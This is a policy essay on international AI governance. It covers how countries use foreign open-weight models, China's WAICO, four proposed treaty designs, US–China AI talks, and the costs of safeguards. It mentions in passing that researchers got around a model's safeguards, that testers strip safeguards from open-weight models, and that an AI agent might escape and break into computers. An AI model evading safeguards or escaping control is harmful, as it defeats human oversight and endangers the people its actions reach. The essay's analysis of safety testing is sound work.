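### Building on other countries' models

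Governments outside the United States and China have mostly tried to avoid depending on either. By late 2025, India's government had arranged for about 38,000 AI chips that researchers and start-ups could rent for less than a dollar an hour. Some were weaker than an H100, but at that scale India could probably have used up its allowance under the diffusion rule quickly. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, India's technology minister said the country would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers to deal with privacy concerns. Sarvam, which the government chose to build an Indian model, also released a model it had adapted from one of Mistral's open-weight models.

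African governments have asked mainly for computing power and money. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, they proposed a $60 billion fund for AI. Much of the practical work uses models built by others. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Kenya, adapted Meta's Llama to answer pregnant women's questions in Swahili. Chile's national AI centre led the development of Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America that is also based on Llama.

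The Gulf states are rich enough to choose the best of American and Chinese technology. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen and run on American chips. Either an American ban on exporting chips or a Chinese ban on releasing models would have made this harder.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models would make countries without frontier developers more dependent without making anyone much safer. He says users would turn to smuggled chips, unauthorised tools and providers that no regulator monitors. He cites a smuggling network that shipped at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips before American authorities dismantled it, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden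 AI tools.

This is good evidence that people evade restrictions. It doesn't show that restrictions increase the danger, since open release gives the same model to people who would never have managed to smuggle anything. Gomes accepts that the weights that give Brazil independence also let a criminal remove the safeguards. He would build checks into chips to confirm what kind of work they are doing, and have an international body with functions like the IAEA's oversee the system. Countries without chipmakers would need to know who controlled those checks, because Brazil would still be dependent if an American company could switch off the chips in its data centres.

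Some governments join both American-led and Chinese-led organisations. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on the supply of chips and AI, in June 2026, and in July signed the agreement for a rival Chinese organisation. Anna Sytnik, a member of an expert council on BRICS, writes in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Washington has drafted a warning that countries in both could lose their place in Pax Silica. If the United States acts on this warning, small countries will have to choose between suppliers for reasons that have little to do with the safety of either.

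### China's position

China presents itself as the defender of countries that are behind in AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 declares that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress. A later Chinese plan, the text of which appears in Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as a possible international public good and also warns of unprecedented risks. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping warned against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*.

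These texts appeal to equal rights to develop AI, a principle any country could accept. A fair test of China's commitment is whether it would still support open access if it had the lead. Beijing's discussions in July about restricting foreign access to its best models suggest that its commitment may weaken as those models approach the frontier. Its domestic rules were never as open, since they prevented Chinese companies from building public chatbots on foreign models.

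China's main institutional proposal is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, warning of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries among the signatories, plus Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Eight more signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and the total had reached 38 by mid-August. No member of the G7 or the EU has joined.

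The agreement covers only civilian AI. Its aims include wider access to AI, a non-discriminatory environment for developing it, and joint action on its risks. The functions Magliveras lists include matching countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, training people, coordinating technical standards and encouraging open-source work. None of them is testing models or inspecting developers. A legal scholar had earlier argued in Völkerrechtsblog for a WAICO with authority to monitor compliance, modelled on the IAEA, but the organisation China founded is much weaker.

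Every member has one vote in the Council, which decides by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. At least two-thirds of the members must attend. If all 38 signatories became members and only the minimum of 26 attended, 18 votes would be enough to pass a decision if everyone present voted. China has no veto, so the other members could outvote it.

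China has other sources of influence. The Secretariat will be in Shanghai, and members pay on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. The Council can also accept money from governments, companies and individuals. Sytnik, who is broadly sympathetic to the organisation, notes that the agreement sets no limit on how much of the budget a single donor can provide and creates no permanent body of independent experts. If China paid for most of the staff and projects, its officials could shape what reached the Council without winning any votes.

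WAICO needs only three ratifications to start work. China's legislature had ratified the agreement by early November, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, reports that Russia's acceptance and the agreement itself both took effect on 26 November. China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

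Members have joined mainly for access and training. Ethiopia's government described its membership as a commitment to digital transformation and international cooperation on technology, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). At the organisation's first summit, Iran called for affordable access to computing power and models for every country, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. China's promises so far are modest. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports a pledge of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, which would give each of the 37 other founding members about 27 a year even if they received them all.

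### Whom China's openness serves

American critics reply that China's appeal to openness is industrial policy too. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that Chinese rules on AI spread along with Chinese data centres, models and advisers. If other countries copy Beijing's requirements for filtering training data and registering models, Chinese products will already comply. An American developer would have to build a censored version, leave the market or accept the damage to its reputation. Wong and Fedasiuk also report that Chinese bodies tried to lead work on 285 international technical standards in 2025, though not all of these concerned AI.

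A rule could favour Chinese developers in the way the argument describes, but there is little evidence that this is happening. Laos and Cambodia are the only countries cited in the argument as having agreed on joint AI standards with China. A government that copied Chinese censorship would also want to censor different things from China. Vietnam has banned films that show Beijing's claims in the South China Sea, so a Chinese model that repeated those claims might well fail a Vietnamese test based on China's. Chinese developers would have to adapt their models too, although they might be more willing to do so.

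In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues that Chinese developers release their weights so that their models become the world's default and take customers and pricing power from American companies. But nobody can charge much for a model that anyone can download, so the developers make very little profit and most of the gain currently goes to users. This is an unusual way to protect an industry, and it may not last.

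Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, expects WAICO to help China mainly by opening markets for its AI and winning support for its positions at the UN. She adds that some leading Chinese models are easier to manipulate than Western ones, and that WAICO could make AI safer if it led to more rigorous testing of Chinese models. WAICO's members have a direct interest in asking for this testing because many of them will use these models in hospitals and government offices.

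## Proposed international rules compared

Four proposals would go further than WAICO and create a power to test or limit AI models, or at least lead towards one.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body certify countries and that certified countries restrict trade with the rest. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues for treating Chinese models like any others and requiring all models to pass safety tests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to halt development beyond set limits. MIRI is a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *The U.S. and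 China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, by the Washington think tank Center for American Progress (2026), urges the two countries to discuss slowing development together.

| Question | Certified countries | One test for all models | Training limit | US–China understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Governments, which then regulate their developers | Every developer that offers a model in the country | Every developer in the world | American and Chinese developers |
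| What triggers it? | AI able to endanger public safety | A model's abilities, if lawmakers choose well | The amount of computing used in training | A "genuine security threat", which nobody has defined yet |
| Who checks? | National regulators, audited by an international body | A regulator or testers it approves | Coalition officials, who monitor chips | Undecided |
| What happens to outsiders? | They lose export markets and perhaps chips | They take the test or stay out of the market | They face chip bans, sanctions and possibly sabotage | They have no part in the talks |
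| Who could profit? | Developers in the countries that write the standards | Developers that keep their models on their own servers | Owners of models already above the limit | The leaders in both countries, if everyone else has to slow down too |

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues want governments to set up an International AI Organization to check whether each country's laws and regulators meet a common minimum standard. National regulators would license and inspect their own developers, so an American laboratory wouldn't have to show its models to foreign inspectors. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. A country might have to enforce both bans to keep its own certificate. A member that left enforcement to others, as treaty members usually prefer to do, would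 then risk losing access to other members' markets.

The proposal answers the protectionism objection by letting any country qualify, whatever the state of its AI industry. The organisation could monitor companies for governments that have no inspectors, which would help a country like Kenya. It or another body would also share safe AI technology.

The import ban is open to the protectionism objection because it covers goods made with AI as well as AI itself. If China had no certificate, a German car could be banned from sale in certified countries because one supplier had used the Chinese model Kimi to write some of the car's software. Customs officers could not detect this by examining the car, so they would have to rely on paperwork, and they could ask for more of it from companies their government wanted to keep out.

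Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, in which treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. But the successful treaties in that study were mainly about trade and finance, so the study is weaker evidence that trade penalties would make a safety treaty work.

Aviation is a better guide. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can restrict airlines from countries that fall short of ICAO standards. After the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones for more than two years, while American airlines could keep expanding on the same routes. The downgrade may have been justified, but it sheltered American airlines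 from competition. It also hurt good Mexican airlines as much as bad ones, because the FAA was rating Mexico's regulator, not individual airlines. A certificate for countries would similarly hurt a careful AI developer in a country with a weak government.

An international AI organisation could let a developer from an uncertified country apply for inspection individually. The EU made a similar exception for an airline. It barred every Indonesian carrier in 2007 but let the national one, Garuda, return in 2009, while most of the others remained barred.

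Experience in finance suggests that such lists may single out non-members. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, published its first list of uncooperative jurisdictions in 2000. None of the 15 it named, which included Panama, the Bahamas and Russia, was a FATF member. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund that being placed on FATF's later "grey list" reduces capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average.

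FATF members' own record was no better. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman sent thousands of emails to firms around the world, posing as customers who wanted to set up anonymous companies. Firms in tax havens asked for proof of identity more often than firms in rich countries did. FATF has since put some members on its grey list, including Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. It has never listed the United States, although its 2016 evaluation gave American rules on disclosing who owns a company the lowest possible rating. An AI organisation would find it just as hard to refuse a certificate to the United States or China, whose developers cause most of the risk.

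Trager and colleagues want its board to represent countries with and without frontier developers, but accept that powerful states may stay away unless they get extra influence. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, reserves board seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology.

### One test for every model

MacCarthy's proposal is the easiest to defend against a charge of protectionism, because it applies regardless of the developer's nationality. Moonshot would lose its exemption from American testing, but it would know what it had to do to stay in the American market.

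The design of the test could still introduce protectionism. Suppose regulators score models from 0 to 100 on how much help with biological weapons a user can get from them, and refuse any model that scores above 50. Two equally capable models would both score 85 without safeguards. The first runs on its developer's servers and refuses nearly all the dangerous questions, so it scores only 10 when tested. The second is open-weight, so the testers remove its safeguards first, and it scores 85. Regulators would therefore allow only the first to be sold.

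Open-weight models do differ from closed ones in how dangerous they are, so the test isn't a pretext for protectionism. But OpenAI and Anthropic could still sell their strongest models, while every open-weight competitor above the limit would disappear from the market. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the test might affect American companies that use them almost as a ban would.

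Whether the test is fair depends partly on how hard testers try to defeat a hosted model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. If testers spend $4,400 stripping the safeguards from a Chinese model, they should spend at least as much attacking an American one.

The protectionism objection to a testing rule also depends on whether open-weight developers have any way to pass. Some evidence suggests they could. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data from which they had filtered out texts about biological threats. The models still lacked this knowledge after the researchers retrained them on 300 million tokens of such texts, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and at 6.9 billion parameters they were far smaller than a frontier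 model. Filtering also seems less promising for hacking, because a model good at finding and repairing software flaws already knows most of what an attacker needs.

### A limit on training

The MIRI draft would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Officials would locate the world's AI chips, bring them into monitored facilities and check how they were being used. The draft would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, which might last for decades.

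This rule would restrict the leading developers too. Its limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law and a tenth of the EU's, so every frontier developer would have to stop at once. Even training DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues openly accept that the agreement gives up the American lead, and MIRI sells no models that the rule could protect from competition.

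The draft creates a commercial problem by stopping new training while preserving access to existing AI that its drafters consider safe. A company that already had a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could presumably keep selling it, but no newcomer could lawfully use more than a hundredth of that computing to train a competitor. The dozen or so companies already above the EU's threshold would have products that nobody else was allowed to match. The leading companies are unlikely to ask for such a halt, because investors who had paid for rapid growth would still lose heavily, but they would have good reason to keep it once it was in force. Governments could reduce this advantage by requiring the owners to license their existing models to anyone at a regulated price.

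The lower limit would affect people far from the frontier. *Defending Compute Thresholds* estimates that 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million. At that rate, 10²² operations would cost about $10,000, so a university group with a modest grant would need official approval for its training run. If the office were slow, approval could take longer than the work itself.

Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods keep making models of a given size more capable. These are serious reasons, but they also mean the limits may have to come down again, which would exclude even more newcomers.

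Countries outside the coalition would face export controls on chips, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects. The drafters estimate that an American halt alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. A halt therefore has to cover everyone. This doesn't explain why the two countries should govern it, which the draft justifies on the grounds that they have the power. The draft allows the council to expand, and offers other members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. France or India might accept those terms if they shared MIRI's estimate of the danger, but the drafters concede that the political will doesn't yet exist even in Washington and Beijing.

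### A US–China understanding on pace

An understanding between the two governments would require much less of them. The Center for American Progress published its proposal in September 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter urging the US government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development. It suggested five results for that month's talks, none of which would by itself slow anyone's AI development: an emergency line, a definition of "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, a joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public, and a statement by the two presidents.

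The definition is most relevant to the protectionism objection. Before the talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV set out two conditions for discussing AI with the United States. The first was to separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and the second was for the United States to prove first that its rules work equally well against its own companies. Any country could set these conditions, whether it was ahead or behind in AI.

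The Center for American Progress considers the second condition mostly met, because Washington had restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI but not Chinese ones, and an Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier models from January 2028. This is too generous, because the federal restrictions came from a framework the administration has kept secret, and Beijing can't tell whether a rule is even-handed without reading it.

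At talks with the United States in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two governments still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments and revived their interest.

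China and the US held the first round of their current AI dialogue in September as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reports that Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. During President Xi's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

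Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that before the channel can work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. A likely case is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. In mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

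The warning channel is almost immune to the protectionism objection, because a warning about an escaped agent protects no company from competition. But it works only after something has gone wrong. Gilad Abiri (2026) argues in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent seemed to agree on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

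The presidents met in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent reported that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. That same week in Shenzhen, Trump had said the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI.

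The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, and the presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia. None of the AI commitments publicly announced by the beginning of December limits how fast a company may develop a model. Those commitments were a dialogue, an incident channel without published rules, an unwritten understanding about military decisions and a promise of guardrails.

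American policy during these weeks gave Chinese officials reason to suspect a trap. The Commerce Department released its rule on overseas data centres two days before the Shenzhen summit. Bessent then described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 1 December China's commerce ministry called the new limits an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, and complained that the US Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026)).

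Placing the dialogue within the trade talks also blurs the line that CCTV asked for. The same officials negotiate tariffs, farm purchases and AI safety, so either side can offer a concession on one in return for a concession on another. This might help them reach a deal, but it might also lead them to drop a useful test in exchange for more soya bean sales.

Other countries have a different worry, which is that the United States and China would be tempted to impose their own pace on everyone. If only American and Chinese developers slowed down, a French one such as Mistral could catch up a little. Banking has a precedent. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on how much capital banks should hold as a cushion against losses, and other countries had to consider whether their banks would face the same rule in New York and London. The Basel Accord followed in 1988, with a minimum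 of 8 per cent of assets weighted by risk. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that American policymakers wanted the accord largely to shift the costs of stricter rules at home onto foreign banks, especially Japanese ones. But Japan won the right to count part of its banks' unrealised gains on shares as capital, which made the rule cheaper for them but left them less safe when share prices collapsed.

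### What the safeguards cost

Most proposals for preventing protectionist use of such rules rely on a few safeguards, all of which have drawbacks. Publishing the criteria has the fewest drawbacks. If a regulator has to publish the abilities it tests for, its methods and its pass marks, a Chinese developer can find out whether an American model passed with a worse result.

Developers can prepare for a published test without making their models any safer. The Federal Reserve faced this problem with its stress tests, which estimate whether large American banks would survive a severe recession. For years it published the scenarios but not the full models it used to calculate losses, partly to stop banks from adjusting their balance sheets to fit the models. Banks complained that they couldn't plan without knowing the rules, and sued in December 2024. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed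 publishing the models. An AI regulator could keep the individual test questions secret and publish everything else, provided it changed the questions regularly and let an independent body check that they were equally difficult for everyone.

Triggers based on ability are harder to apply than triggers based on origin. A regulator knows immediately whether a developer is Chinese, but it has to run tests to find out what a model can do, and a poor test will miss some dangerous models. Shipping inspectors consider both the individual ship and the country whose flag it flies. Under the Paris Memorandum, an agreement among European countries and Canada, ports inspect high-risk ships roughly every six months and low-risk ones every two or three years. A ship's risk rating depends on its age, type and inspection record, and on how often inspectors have recently detained other ships flying the same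 flag. A country with a bad record can improve its rating by supervising its ships better. An AI regulator could similarly treat a developer's home country as evidence that counts for less as the developer's own record grows.

Public payment for testing would stop developers from choosing lenient testers, but attempts to reform credit ratings show how difficult it is to introduce. Bond issuers normally choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and before the 2008 crisis those agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board to assign agencies to complicated securities, but the final law replaced this with a study, and regulators never created the board. Public payment may also lengthen queues, because an office with a fixed budget can't hire more testers when several companies finish their models in the same month. A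 fee for each model would solve most of that, because the budget would grow with the work.

Mutual recognition of test results saves money, mainly for small developers. If five countries each charged $1 million for their own tests, a company with $50 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on testing, compared with 2% if all five accepted one result. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical goods, has testing bodies review one another's work and forbids countries in its schemes from repeating tests, as Trager and colleagues describe.

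But recognition can spread one regulator's mistake around the world. Most aviation authorities relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash and two days before the FAA did, which showed the value of independent judgement. Chinese airlines, however, didn't resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA had cleared it. Relations between China and the United States were bad by then, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether China was being cautious or retaliating.

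The United States and China could more easily recognize each other's test results for open-weight models than for closed ones. An American laboratory can download Kimi and repeat a Chinese test, whereas a Chinese laboratory needs Anthropic's cooperation to repeat an American test on Claude.

An expiry date forces a government to justify its rule again after conditions have changed. This would suit export controls defended as a temporary measure, and compute limits that cover more companies every year. But a useful rule could lapse because a legislature is busy, or a developer could hold back a finished model until the rule expires. Expiry may also have no effect. The US Export Administration Act lapsed in 2001, and successive presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency every year until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. Renewals also give industry a chance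 to influence the rules. The law that lets the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their products expires every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms of each renewal with those companies.

The last safeguard, access for countries that comply, does the most to address the complaint that rules lock in the present leaders. The main treaty on pollution from ships has a simple version of this safeguard. Its members apply the same requirements to ships from non-member countries, so a ship can enter port by meeting the standard even if its government never signed. FATF has also kept political disputes somewhat separate from its technical lists. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine but didn't blacklist it, although Ukraine asked it to.

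In an AI agreement, cutting off access for those who stop complying would have the greatest drawbacks where it covers chips. Ports can turn away a ship that stops complying, but a government that has received 100,000 chips still has them if it expels the inspectors. Suppliers could deliver chips in instalments, or keep them in data centres that the suppliers can monitor and switch off. Either would make the agreement safer, but would leave the buyer dependent on the supplier for as long as the agreement lasted.
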